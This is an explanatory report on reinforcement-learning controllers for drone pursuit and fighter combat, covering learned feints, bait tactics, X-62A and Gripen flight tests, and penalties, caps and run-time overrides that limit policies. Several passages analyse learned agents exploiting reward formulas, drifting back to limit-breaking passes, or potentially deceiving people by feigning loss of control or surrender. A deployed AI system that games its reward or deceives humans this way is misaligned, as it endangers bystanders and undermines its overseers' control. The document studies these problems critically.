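| Small (8 × 8 × 5 m) | Pure pursuit | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Small | Proportional navigation | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% |
| Small | Learned | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Large (40 × 40 × 14 m) | Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Large | Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Large | Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

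The learned pursuer caught the learned evader more often than either conventional pursuer did. But in the large arena it caught a motionless target in only about a fifth of fights, and most of the others ran out of time. The evader had always tried to escape during training, so the pursuer had probably never trained against one that stayed still. An intruder could therefore defeat this pursuer by staying still, much as a weak Go player could defeat KataGo.

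These figures do not measure how much the feints helped. Against pure pursuit in the large arena, the learned evader escaped in 74.6% of fights, but in nearly all of those escapes the pursuer had crashed because its guidance ignores the walls. An evader that never feinted might therefore have escaped nearly as often.

Gavin and colleagues write that the learned evader had a higher escape rate than the rule-based one against every pursuer in both arenas, but their results show two exceptions. Against pure pursuit in the small arena, the learned evader escaped in 40.0% of fights and the rule-based evader in 47.9%. Against the learned pursuer in the large arena, the learned evader escaped in 31.9% and the rule-based evader in 50.4%. The learned pursuer had trained against the agile learned evader but never against the rule-based one, so the rule-based evader escaped more often because it was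 unfamiliar, even though it was cruder.

### From simulation to real flight

In the real-world test, a real drone in an indoor arena chased an evader simulated on a computer. Cameras tracked the drone, and the computer sent it commands by radio. The drone flew for 28 seconds without crashing and made seven catches, or one every four seconds, close to the average of 3.8 seconds in the matching simulation. Gavin and colleagues had not retrained the policy for the real drone. The result is encouraging for the pursuer, but no real drone performed the evader's feints, and 28 seconds is too short to establish a catch rate.

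In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) flew real drones, weighing about 40 grams, as both pursuer and evader. Over 42 flights, they tested learned policies against each other, against conventional controllers and against manually controlled drones. They trained each policy against a stored population of opponents, including simple ones, which should reduce the kind of weakness that the hovering target exposed. Unlike the published AlphaDogfight scoring, their reward is meant to discourage violent head-on interceptions, by cutting the capture bonus when the pursuer closes in too fast.

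Training by competition may also help policies transfer to real aircraft. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) describes racing drones that were rewarded for winning, with no separate reward for following the course. The drones learned to overtake and block, and their policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress round the course.

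Tactics that work in a duel may fail in a larger group. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strategies optimised for solo or head-to-head racing lead to more collisions and fewer finished races as the number of drones grows. This is partly because each drone pushes down air that disturbs the others, and a drone cannot learn about this effect by flying alone.

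### One aircraft draws fire while the other attacks

In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated fights between two pairs of aircraft that start at opposite ends of an area 200 kilometres long. Each aircraft carries four missiles. A fight ends when one side loses both aircraft, an aircraft leaves the area, or 800 seconds pass. The side with more survivors wins.

Their program makes decisions at two levels. A high-level policy uses the positions of friends, enemies and missiles to give each aircraft a role, such as "leader" or "supporter". The aircraft keeps that role for a fixed period, which stops it from switching back and forth. A low-level policy then chooses one of 12 commands based partly on the role, such as turning 30 degrees towards the target, diving or launching a missile, and an autopilot carries out the command. The reward does not specify what a supporter should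 do, so the difference between the roles has to come from training.

Both aircraft share a reward for winning and for each kill, and a penalty for each loss. Each also loses points when a missile gets close or when it leaves the area, and earns points for flying towards the nearest enemy:

pointing reward = (1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

Here θ is the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the enemy, d is the distance to the enemy and D is the maximum engagement range.

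Liu and colleagues describe a tactic they call "bait-and-flank", in which the supporter keeps flying forward and draws the enemy's fire while the leader moves out to the side into a good position to attack. In the fight they present, both aircraft then evade the incoming missiles and fire at the same enemy from different angles. Drawing fire puts the supporter in extra danger, but it is not sacrificed and later destroys a target itself.

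The pointing reward offers a simpler explanation for the supporter's forward flight than Liu and colleagues' account, in which it flies forward "deliberately" to draw fire. At half the maximum range, an aircraft flying straight at the enemy earns about 0.61 per step, before weighting, and one flying at right angles earns about 0.30. The supporter therefore gets the larger reward whether or not anyone shoots at it. The leader's move to the side is better evidence of a learned tactic, because the leader gives up some of this reward for a better shot later.

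The program's win rate during training peaked at 87%. In a tournament against other learning programs, with 200 fights per pairing, it averaged 69.9%. Neither figure measures how much the tactic helped, because the program may have won most of its fights without it. In the fight where the program used bait, the enemy aircraft followed fixed rules. If those rules direct an aircraft to fire at the nearest threat, for example, whichever aircraft flies ahead becomes the bait, and the enemy never learns to ignore it.

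A companion study suggests that high win rates do not require the tactic. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) used almost the same two-against-two scenario, with 10 commands and no assigned roles. Its program won about 90% of its training fights. In the example Li and colleagues present, the aircraft avoid missiles, turn back towards the enemy and fire at close range, and they describe no bait. A version trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty had a high win rate, which they attribute mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. The two studies' programs faced different opponents in training, so their win rates do not show which is better.

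### Restricting aircraft to three kinds of behaviour

Designers who want fewer surprises can limit what each aircraft may do. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained three flying policies for each of two aircraft types, the F-16 and the older A-4. The "engage" policy is for getting behind an enemy, "attack" is for shooting it down and "defend" is for getting away. As Lockheed Martin had done, the team then froze these policies and trained a "commander" policy to choose among them. They say they preferred a small set because it reflects the core tactics of real engagements, where simplicity and robustness matter more than variety.

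The reward was also designed to favour conventional attacks. The attack policy earned 10 points for a kill from directly behind the enemy and as little as 1 from the least favourable angle. The damage formula in the AlphaDogfight Trials did not favour attacks from behind over attacks from other angles.

The restricted teams won 90% of fights with three aircraft on each side, 87% with five and 83% with ten, over 1,000 fights at each size. A single network that flew the aircraft directly, without the three policies, won none. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the restriction, because the unrestricted network also trained without the gradual curriculum and varied opponents used to train the three policies. It might have done much better with them.

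The opponents used the same three policies and picked among them at random, with fixed probabilities. The results therefore show that a trained commander chooses better than chance, but not how its team would fare against an enemy with different tactics. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that fixed flying policies may adapt poorly to new situations. If countering an enemy's tactic required a fourth kind of behaviour, the commander could not select it.

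In return, the restriction makes the team easier to monitor, because its designers can record which policy each aircraft is using. Attack accounted for 76% of the choices in three-against-three fights and 72% in ten-against-ten, where the commander chose engage and defend slightly more often. A supervisor could understand such a record during a fight. In a related study, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) used only a "fight" and an "escape" policy for each aircraft type, and likewise argued that separating the parts makes the program's behaviour easier to explain.

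Tactics can still be unpredictable when a controller has only a short list of options. Each flying policy still learned how to use the stick and throttle, which is how Lockheed Martin's shooters discovered the head-on attack. The options can also combine in unexpected ways. With the 12 commands that Liu, Gao and colleagues allowed, two aircraft have 144 joint choices at each step and about 4 × 10²¹ possible sequences over ten steps. Even a commander with three policies could create a bait by telling one aircraft to defend, so that the enemy chases it, and another to attack the pursuer. To rule out baiting, designers would have to restrict combinations of manoeuvres as well as individual ones.

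### Whether the tactics were "emergent"

Researchers often call a behaviour emergent when they did not program it directly. The word can also imply that the behaviour was new or unexpected, but these claims need separate evidence.

People already knew both tactics. Fighters and athletes have long feinted, and Liu, Gao and colleagues list flanking, "bait-and-switch" and decoy tactics with a leader and a wingman in their introduction as examples of the coordination that air combat needs. They were hoping for something like the behaviour they found. Bait-and-flank is therefore a known tactic that a program rediscovered, and although the individual turns were unpredictable, the type of tactic was hardly unforeseen, even for these designers.

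Feints were not new to machine learning either. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), a simulated football player learned to move quickly left and right near the ball to fool a defender. Gavin and colleagues cite this paper, so they had some reason to expect deceptive movement. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) described a learned attacker that waited to lure a defender closer. The pursuer's use of both sides of its net is more likely to have been unforeseen, although Gavin and colleagues do not say whether they expected it.

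The training signal can also strongly shape a behaviour that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), simulated footballers learned to cooperate from simple rewards that did not themselves favour cooperation. That is a fairly strict standard for emergence, and DRG-MAPPO does not quite meet it. Its designers also trained the network to predict which enemy each aircraft should target, using a formula that favours enemies that friendly missiles are already tracking. They call concentrated fire emergent because they did not reward it, but this extra task encouraged it.

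Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, similarly report that baiting and dodging arose among pursuing and evading drones purely from competition. Their simulator scores an evader outside the pursuer's cone of view as if it were at the maximum distance. This directly rewards slipping out of the cone, so dodging is unsurprising, though baiting is less obvious from the reward formula.

The evidence for both feints and baiting is also weak. Gavin and colleagues measured catch rates over thousands of fights but showed the feint in a picture, and Liu, Gao and colleagues showed bait-and-flank in one fight. Neither team counted how often the behaviour occurred. If a pattern resembling a bait appeared by accident in 2% of fights, someone who looked through 200 recordings would have a 98% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

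Better tests would not be difficult. A movement is a feint only if it helps because the opponent reacts to it. Researchers could restart a fight just before the movement, once with the normal pursuer and once with a pursuer that ignores it. If the evader gains an advantage only in the first case, the movement was a feint. To test the bait, they could force the supporter to turn away in several hundred fights and see whether the leader gets fewer kills. Outsiders can seldom run such tests because few studies release their code. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026), only 6 of the 22 studies in the main comparison have open code.

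### A decoy with a crew and a feint aimed at a person

Li and colleagues list "zero personnel risk" among the attractions of uncrewed combat aircraft, and a reward that counts every lost aircraft equally suits aircraft with no one aboard. For example, two plans might be equally likely to destroy the enemy. Each of two aircraft has a 0.20 chance of being shot down under the ordinary plan, while under the bait plan the decoy has a 0.35 chance and the attacker a 0.05 chance. Both plans lose 0.4 aircraft on average, so a shared penalty for losses favours neither.

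If a pilot flies the decoy, the bait plan raises that pilot's risk from 20% to 35%, and placing any extra weight on the crewed aircraft favors the ordinary plan. If the pilot flies the attacker and the decoy is empty, the bait plan cuts the pilot's risk from 20% to 5% and becomes very attractive. Simpson's concern about shifting risk among a commander's own troops applies fully to the crewed decoy, but not to the empty one, since nobody is aboard.

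A policy can make this distinction only if its observations show which aircraft have crews. In DRG-MAPPO, an aircraft receives its partner's distance, heading, speed and remaining missiles, but not whether the partner has a crew. If an armed force put a pilot in one of the aircraft without changing the program, the high-level policy could use the pilot as bait. This may soon matter, because Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues plan to train mixed teams of human pilots and learned policies. The designers of such a team would have to include the crew's presence in the observations and account for it in the reward, and probably let the pilot refuse the role.

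A feint can have worse consequences when it deceives a person than when it deceives the drone with the net. That drone had no memory and no representation of the evader's intent, and its mistakes led only to missed catches. A pilot or air-defence operator who sees a drone turn sharply towards them has to judge whether it is attacking. If they mistake a feint for an attack, they may shoot, or report an attack that never took place. If the drone was trained with a reward for escaping, the feint would still count as a success.

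A learned evader will also use any signal that helps it escape. In the net experiment, it could deceive only through its movement. A drone that had lights and a radio and faced human opponents might learn to appear out of control, or to appear to obey an order to land, if people then held their fire. The law of war permits some deceptions as ruses and forbids others as perfidy, but the evader's reward would not distinguish between them. Designers could deny the policy control of the lights and the radio, but the drone would still need to slow down, descend and hover in ordinary flight, and it could use those movements to deceive.

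Such deception would also affect people outside the fight. Gavin and colleagues explain that the learned pursuer was poor at catching a stationary drone because it had to account for the drone fleeing at any moment. Guards who had repeatedly seen a drone stop and then dart away would come to expect this, and might shoot at the next one that stopped, even though it could belong to a hobbyist who had just realised that the area was closed.

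## Learned controllers in real fighter aircraft and the limits placed on them

Gavin and colleagues flew a real drone for 28 seconds in an indoor arena against a simulated evader. In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began letting learned policies fly a full-sized fighter with people aboard, and nine months later they flew it against another crewed jet. An attack like Heron's, with head-on passes at 100 feet, could then have killed someone. The engineers needed ways to limit what a policy could do without scripting how it should fight.

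### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 with flight controls that engineers can reprogram to imitate other aircraft. A learned policy sends the aircraft commands as it would to a simulated jet, and pilots in the cockpit can switch the policy off.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, for which the AlphaDogfight Trials were preparation, originally planned to fly small-scale aircraft before moving to a jet trainer. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL, which built the AlphaDogfight simulator, expected the small-scale dogfights that year and the jet trainer flights from late 2023. DARPA then went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Skipping the small aircraft also removed a chance to find mistakes in flight before anyone was on board.

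The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range, and DARPA's agents flew dogfights against simulated opponents. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied the dogfighting agents. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

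Such differences matter because a policy learns how the simulated aircraft responds to its commands. If the real aircraft rolls slightly more slowly, every turn starts late, and the aircraft soon reaches positions that were rare in training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes testing agents in simulation, then with real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then in supervised flight to catch such problems. The company's engineers still found that simulation and flight did not match exactly, and they revised the agents between flights.

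Another remedy is to vary the simulation's conditions at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School used it with simplified simulations in Have Remy, a 2025 project on evading missiles. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that they hoped the real aircraft would fall somewhere within the variations. For example, a policy trained with roll delays between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds should cope with a real delay of 0.2 seconds, even if the engineers never measured it, but it might not cope with a delay of 0.4 seconds. SAMUEL's designers had relied on the same reasoning when they added noise to their missile simulation.

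In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, progressing from defensive flying to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is more plausibly their closing speed than the speed of either jet. By then the programme had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

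On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A with a safety pilot while agents controlled the aircraft. The flight showed the Air Force's confidence in the arrangement, but one flight adds little evidence about the agents' skill or safety. In all these tests, the learned component controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres, and the weapons were simulated.

### What officials published and what they withheld

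Officials published a good deal about safety but almost nothing about who won the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department update saying that the team trained and tested the agents to meet requirements that included staying within the aircraft's flight envelope, avoiding collisions, obeying combat training rules and keeping to the zones where weapons may be used. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said there were "no violations of the training rules" during the campaign. The two pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, according to Defense News (2024).

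These claims apply to the whole system more than to the learned policies. The X-62A also had "safety trips", software limits that stopped an agent from doing something dangerous or forbidden. If a trip stopped an agent just before it came too close, the record would show no violation and no action by the pilots. No published account gives the number of times the trips intervened, which would be the best available measure of how the policies themselves behaved.

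The number of flights is also small. Even if a single unchanging policy had flown all 21 without breaking a rule, its true violation rate could still be as high as 13% of flights at the 95% confidence level. The risk per engagement would be lower, because each flight included several. But the policy did change, almost daily according to TWZ, and pilots switched between agents in the air, so the 21 flights were spread across a series of agents, none of which flew for long.

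The jets also stayed well outside the minimum separation, which is the limit that matters most for a tactic like Heron's. Shield AI lists 1,000 feet of separation and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the criteria for stopping an engagement. If 2,000 feet was the closest pass, no agent came near the 1,000-foot threshold. This was sensible test planning, but the tests don't show how an agent would behave when a shot was available only at 600 feet.

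Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Hefron withheld the win-loss ratio for national security reasons and said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. His refusal is weak evidence of who won, because the U.S. Air Force's manual of training rules, *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), already restricts training results that would reveal what a weapon system can and cannot do.

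Some people involved have been more open. Kendall said in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", though DefenseScoop's report does not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Shield AI's own case study gives more modest targets for allowing an agent to fly. The agent should score a kill in more than 90% of fights that it starts with an advantage, and lose fewer than 10% of those that it starts on the defensive. Nobody outside the programme can compare any of these figures with the results of the actual flights.

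Officials have reported that the X-62A stayed within the limits placed on it, but they have withheld the performance figures needed to judge whether any unforeseen tactic was acceptable.

Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that some of the agents' behaviour differed from what officials had expected, but he did not describe it. He defined trust as whether an agent achieves the objectives of the dogfight while following pilots' norms. This definition allows unforeseen tactics that stay within those norms, so its value depends on how good the norms are.

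Shield AI's case study describes one limit that changed a tactic. Pilots complained that the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The engineers added this constraint to the training and report that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021, so the tactic may have been a later version of Heron's head-on attack, although the case study does not make that connection.

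### A penalty for coming too close

Engineers can impose the 500-foot minimum from the training rules by subtracting points when the controller breaks it, by capping how often the controller may break it during training, or by adding a second system that takes over in flight.

Suppose that a controller has two ways to attack with its gun. A close pass wins 80% of fights but comes within 500 feet of the opponent in 30% of them. A wide pass wins 68% and comes within 500 feet in 1%. The reward is 1 for a win, and the designers subtract a penalty p from any fight in which the controller breaks the limit. The expected scores are

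close pass: 0.80 − 0.30p
wide pass: 0.68 − 0.01p

and they are equal when p is about 0.41. With a penalty of 0.3, the close pass scores 0.710 and the wide pass 0.677, so training favours the close pass and the designers get violations in 30% of fights despite the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, the scores are 0.650 and 0.675, and training favours the wide pass.

A penalty lowers the score for violations but does not prevent them. If further training improves the close pass until it wins 95% of fights, its score at p = 0.5 rises to 0.80. The controller then returns to the close pass because the extra wins outweigh the penalty, even though the designers have changed nothing.

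A fixed penalty is also the same at 499 feet as at 50, and at 501 feet there is no penalty to signal that the limit is close. Air traffic researchers therefore often make the penalty gradual. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the penalty grows steeply as the predicted distance between two aircraft approaches five nautical miles, the separation standard in that setting. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a drone in a near collision loses a full point, and both drones are removed from the simulation, so neither can earn any more reward.

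Such penalties can work very well under the conditions of training. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a drone policy that had almost no near collisions as long as its satellite positions were accurate. The policy had learned to slow down early and adjust smoothly because doing so had scored well. Nothing in it checks the distance against a limit, so an error in the reported position can make the same behavior unsafe. In the fighter example, a controller that receives a distance of 700 feet when the true distance is 450 will fly on, and a penalty applied during training cannot stop it.

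### A cap on violations during training

Designers who do not know the right penalty can state the limit and let the training find the price. *Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep expected violations below a chosen cap:

maximise E[reward], subject to E[violations] ≤ d

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a chapter on safe learning, presents constraints of this kind for systems in which safety is a requirement and not an optional penalty. One common method, Lagrangian relaxation, keeps the penalty p but changes it as training proceeds. After each round, the software measures the share of fights with a violation, v, and updates the penalty:

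new p = p + η × (v − d), but never below zero

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while violations exceed the cap and falls while they are below it.

In the fighter example, let the cap be 5% of fights and η be 1. An air force would want a far lower cap, but 5% simplifies the arithmetic. Training starts with p at 0.3. At that penalty the close pass scores higher, so the controller flies it and breaks the limit in 30% of fights. This raises p by 0.25 to 0.55. The controller then switches to the wide pass, violations fall to 1%, and p drops by 0.04 a round, reaching 0.39 after four rounds. The close pass then scores higher again, and the cycle repeats.

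Over many rounds, the controller uses the close pass about 14% of the time. It wins 69.7% of fights, the most it can under the cap, and breaks the limit in exactly 5%. Whenever the penalty falls below the break-even value of about 0.41, which the designers would otherwise have had to guess, the controller returns to the close pass and the penalty jumps by 0.25. With a much smaller η, the jumps would be smaller and the penalty would stay close to 0.41. If the close pass later becomes more effective, the penalty rises too, so the improvement cannot push violations above the cap as it could with a fixed penalty.

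This guarantee covers an average over all fights, so a controller can meet it and still be dangerous in one kind of fight. If a tenth of fights start nose to nose and all the violations happen there, the controller can break the limit in half of those fights and still meet the 5% cap. The designers could set a separate cap for nose-to-nose starts, but they would first have to recognise them as a separate danger. The guarantee also applies to simulated fights, and real ones may differ.

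The cycle can also make the 5% figure misleading, because it is an average over many rounds and the engineers install the policy from only one. If they stop training just after the close pass has returned, they will install a policy that breaks the limit in 30% of fights. Smaller adjustments and better control of the penalty reduce this problem, and testing the final policy by itself should expose it.

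A cap of zero would not help, because even the wide pass breaks the limit in 1% of fights. The only policy in the example that meets such a cap is one that never attacks.

### A separate system that overrides the policy

*Run-time assurance* limits how the aircraft responds to the policy's commands without changing the policy. F-16s already carry a system of this type to keep pilots from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

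*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, the Simplex architecture, which adds three parts to the policy. A monitor watches for an imminent safety violation, a backup controller computes a safe response, and a switch transfers control to the backup when the monitor triggers it. The backup doesn't need to be able to fight, so it can be much simpler than the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental, because engineers can verify a simple controller far more easily than a neural network. This makes the design very attractive for aircraft because, as Valpiani pointed out in 2024, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

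In the fighter example, the monitor calculates many times a second how close the two jets would come if the backup turn began immediately. The policy may continue until that distance falls to 500 feet. The backup then has to take over, because waiting any longer would make it impossible to keep the jets at least 500 feet apart.

The backup may have to take control early. If two jets fly straight at each other, they might close at 1,760 feet per second (1,200 miles per hour). A turn at seven times the force of gravity takes about 2.1 seconds to move an aircraft 500 feet sideways, and rolling into the turn might take another half second. The override must therefore begin 2.6 seconds before the jets would meet, when they are about 4,600 feet apart. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials did no damage beyond 3,000 feet, so at this speed the override would end any head-on attack before the controller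 could fire.

An abrupt switch disturbs a pilot and can disrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the two sets of commands instead:

command = (1 − w) × policy's command + w × backup's command
w = e^(−βm)

Here m is the margin that would remain at the tightest point of the backup manoeuvre, and β sets how quickly the backup gains weight as m shrinks. With β at 0.01 per foot, a predicted closest distance of 800 feet leaves a margin of 300 feet and gives the backup a weight of 5%. At 600 feet its weight is 37%, and at 500 feet or less it has full control. The calculation also requires the manoeuvre to end in a condition that the aircraft can safely maintain, such as level flight above the minimum height.

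Singletary and colleagues tested the system on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and *g*, the load on aircraft and crew measured in multiples of gravity. The altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The researchers report success at all 14 test points. In the load test, the measured *g* briefly and slightly exceeded its limits because the aircraft responded with a small delay. An overshoot that small is harmless, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee applies only to a model of the aircraft, in this case a simplified one without wind.

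A human deliberately trying to break the limits is a demanding test, and the system works the same way regardless of who gives the commands. But none of the 14 test points involved keeping away from another aircraft, which is harder because an aircraft can manoeuvre, unlike the ground or an airspace boundary. The 4,600-foot calculation was based on an opponent flying straight on. If the opponent turns to the same side at the same time, the jets can remain on a collision course. The monitor could be designed for the worst possible turn by the opponent, but then it would have to intervene even earlier. Under the Air Force manual, human pilots must be similarly cautious and assume that an adversary has not seen them and may move unpredictably.

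Researchers have tested collision-avoidance systems that override learned controllers in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A controlled by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A run-time system steered the X-62A away from another aircraft in its path. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further by not requiring a verified backup. Their system checks each proposed plan and, if it fails, keeps to the last plan that passed. They prove that this prevents collisions within groups of F-16s, even when the neural networks issue unsafe commands. The proof covers only aircraft in a group that shares the system, so it does not extend to an opponent.

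The override can also come too late or be unable to satisfy every safety limit at once. If a fight begins with the jets 400 feet apart, no system can undo the violation. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) reports that simulated air taxis broke their safety limits only when a training run started them in an unsafe position. The study mainly addresses conflicts in which turning away from one aircraft leads towards another. A fighter at low altitude has the same problem if the only turn that avoids its opponent takes it below the minimum height.

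### What a limit costs

In the example, replacing the close pass with the wide one lowers the win rate from 80% to 68%. An override added after training could lower it further, because the controller would keep starting close passes that the override interrupts, and it would never have practised what to do next. In the air taxi study, policies trained with the safety system switched on consistently did better than those trained without it. However, a policy trained this way may learn to depend on the override if it never experiences the consequences of its own mistakes.

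The three methods also differ in how easily a commander can lift the limit. The 500-foot rule is for training, and in war a force might accept closer passes. With run-time assurance, engineers could change one number. A policy trained under a penalty or a cap might not have learned to make useful close passes, so engineers would have to retrain and retest it.

In real flights, a limit on a learned controller can exclude a tactic before anyone has judged it. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of missile-evading agents for the Have Remy project, and the Test Pilot School flew at least five of them on the X-62A in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The missiles were simulated, and the agents controlled only the aircraft's manoeuvres. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, mostly saw familiar evasions, such as weaving or rolling over and pulling, but sometimes an agent did something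 he did not recognise as a traditional technique.

In one case, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose away. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent's wide outside turn lifted them out of their seats and ended in a dive. Wang, who was in the front seat, called the flight "extremely nauseating". The turn took the crew below 0 *g*, so the load limits in Singletary and colleagues' test, which ran from 0.2 to 4 *g*, would have blocked it whether or not it was a good way to avoid a missile.

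The turn's value remains unknown, because the project was meant to test whether agents could transfer from simulation to flight, not to avoid every missile. The crew took over if an agent exceeded the safety parameters, and they evidently tolerated the turn. Its load would matter much less on an uncrewed aircraft. If the turn does defeat missiles, an uncrewed aircraft that inherits load limits meant for a crew would give up a good tactic for no benefit.

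Limits also cover only the dangers that somebody listed. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the early dogfight simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure and that the team added one before the flights. Engineers knew that danger well and the simulations still omitted it, so less familiar dangers could be missed too. A controller that never comes within 500 feet of its opponent could still drive that opponent towards the ground, or fly through wreckage from an aircraft it had just shot down.

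The training rules set more than one minimum distance. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and for many training flights with student pilots, and to 1,500 feet in one kind of night exercise. Large radar aircraft have their own protected space. A monitor without information about the time of day would keep enforcing 500 feet after dark and allow violations. The 84-page manual also tells aircrew to use sound judgement in situations it does not clearly define. Programmers can copy the distances into a safety system, but a monitor that only checks numbers cannot apply that judgement.

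The methods work better together than alone. A penalty or cap in training teaches the controller to avoid the limit most of the time, so the override rarely has to act. The override catches some of the cases that training missed. The X-62A combined training, safety trips and human pilots. But if engineers design the training and the safety trips from the same list of dangers, neither will cover a danger missing from that list, and only the pilots could react to it.

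### The Gripen E and uncrewed combat aircraft

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab put a learned agent into an ordinary modern fighter, the Gripen E. The German company Helsing (2025) trained the agent, Centaur, by self-play. Centaur flew the aircraft over the Baltic Sea three times between May 28 and June 3, and its opponent on the last flight was a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) instead reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". That may refer to simulated opponents, since both companies describe all three as flights.

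Centaur had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres but not of its weapons, which were simulated. It told the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. In some fights, the testers cut off data from command and control to see whether the agent could manage without it. Helsing claims Centaur has human-level skill, and Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat such an opponent, but neither statement is a substitute for a win rate.

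These fights took place beyond visual range, so a 500-foot limit would rarely have mattered. The important tactical choices were how close to let an enemy missile come and when to launch one's own. Centaur's pilot still decides whether to fire, but the agent's manoeuvres determine which shots are available and how exposed the aircraft is when they become available. A pilot who does not understand why Centaur turned has a few seconds to decide whether to take the shot it recommends. The pilot is in a similar position to Simpson's commander, except that the agent has already carried out the manoeuvring part of the plan.

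In February 2026, two prototypes for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is meant to supply drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, flew with "mission autonomy" software from outside suppliers. FlightGlobal reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick on February 12, and that Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind on February 24. Anduril then announced that the YFQ-44A had used both Hivemind and its own software, Lattice, in a single flight. Anduril's engineering chief credited a shared government software architecture for the quick integration, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026).

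These flights are weaker evidence about learned tactics than the X-62A tests. Shield AI also flew software from its Hivemind family on the X-62A, but the company says Hivemind combines several techniques and uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate". The term "mission autonomy" can cover both learned policies and hand-written rules. Shield AI described the February tests as tests of integration, mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviour. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes the company's flight as semi-autonomous.

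The software directed the aircraft's movements, and nothing in these announcements indicates that a learned policy controlled weapons. In separate flights, Anduril was testing how the YFQ-44A carried inert missile bodies. The Aviationist (2026) expects the current generation to take off, patrol between set points and land by itself, and to release weapons after a person has assigned the task. It expects later versions to add abilities such as evading missiles, which Have Remy tested.

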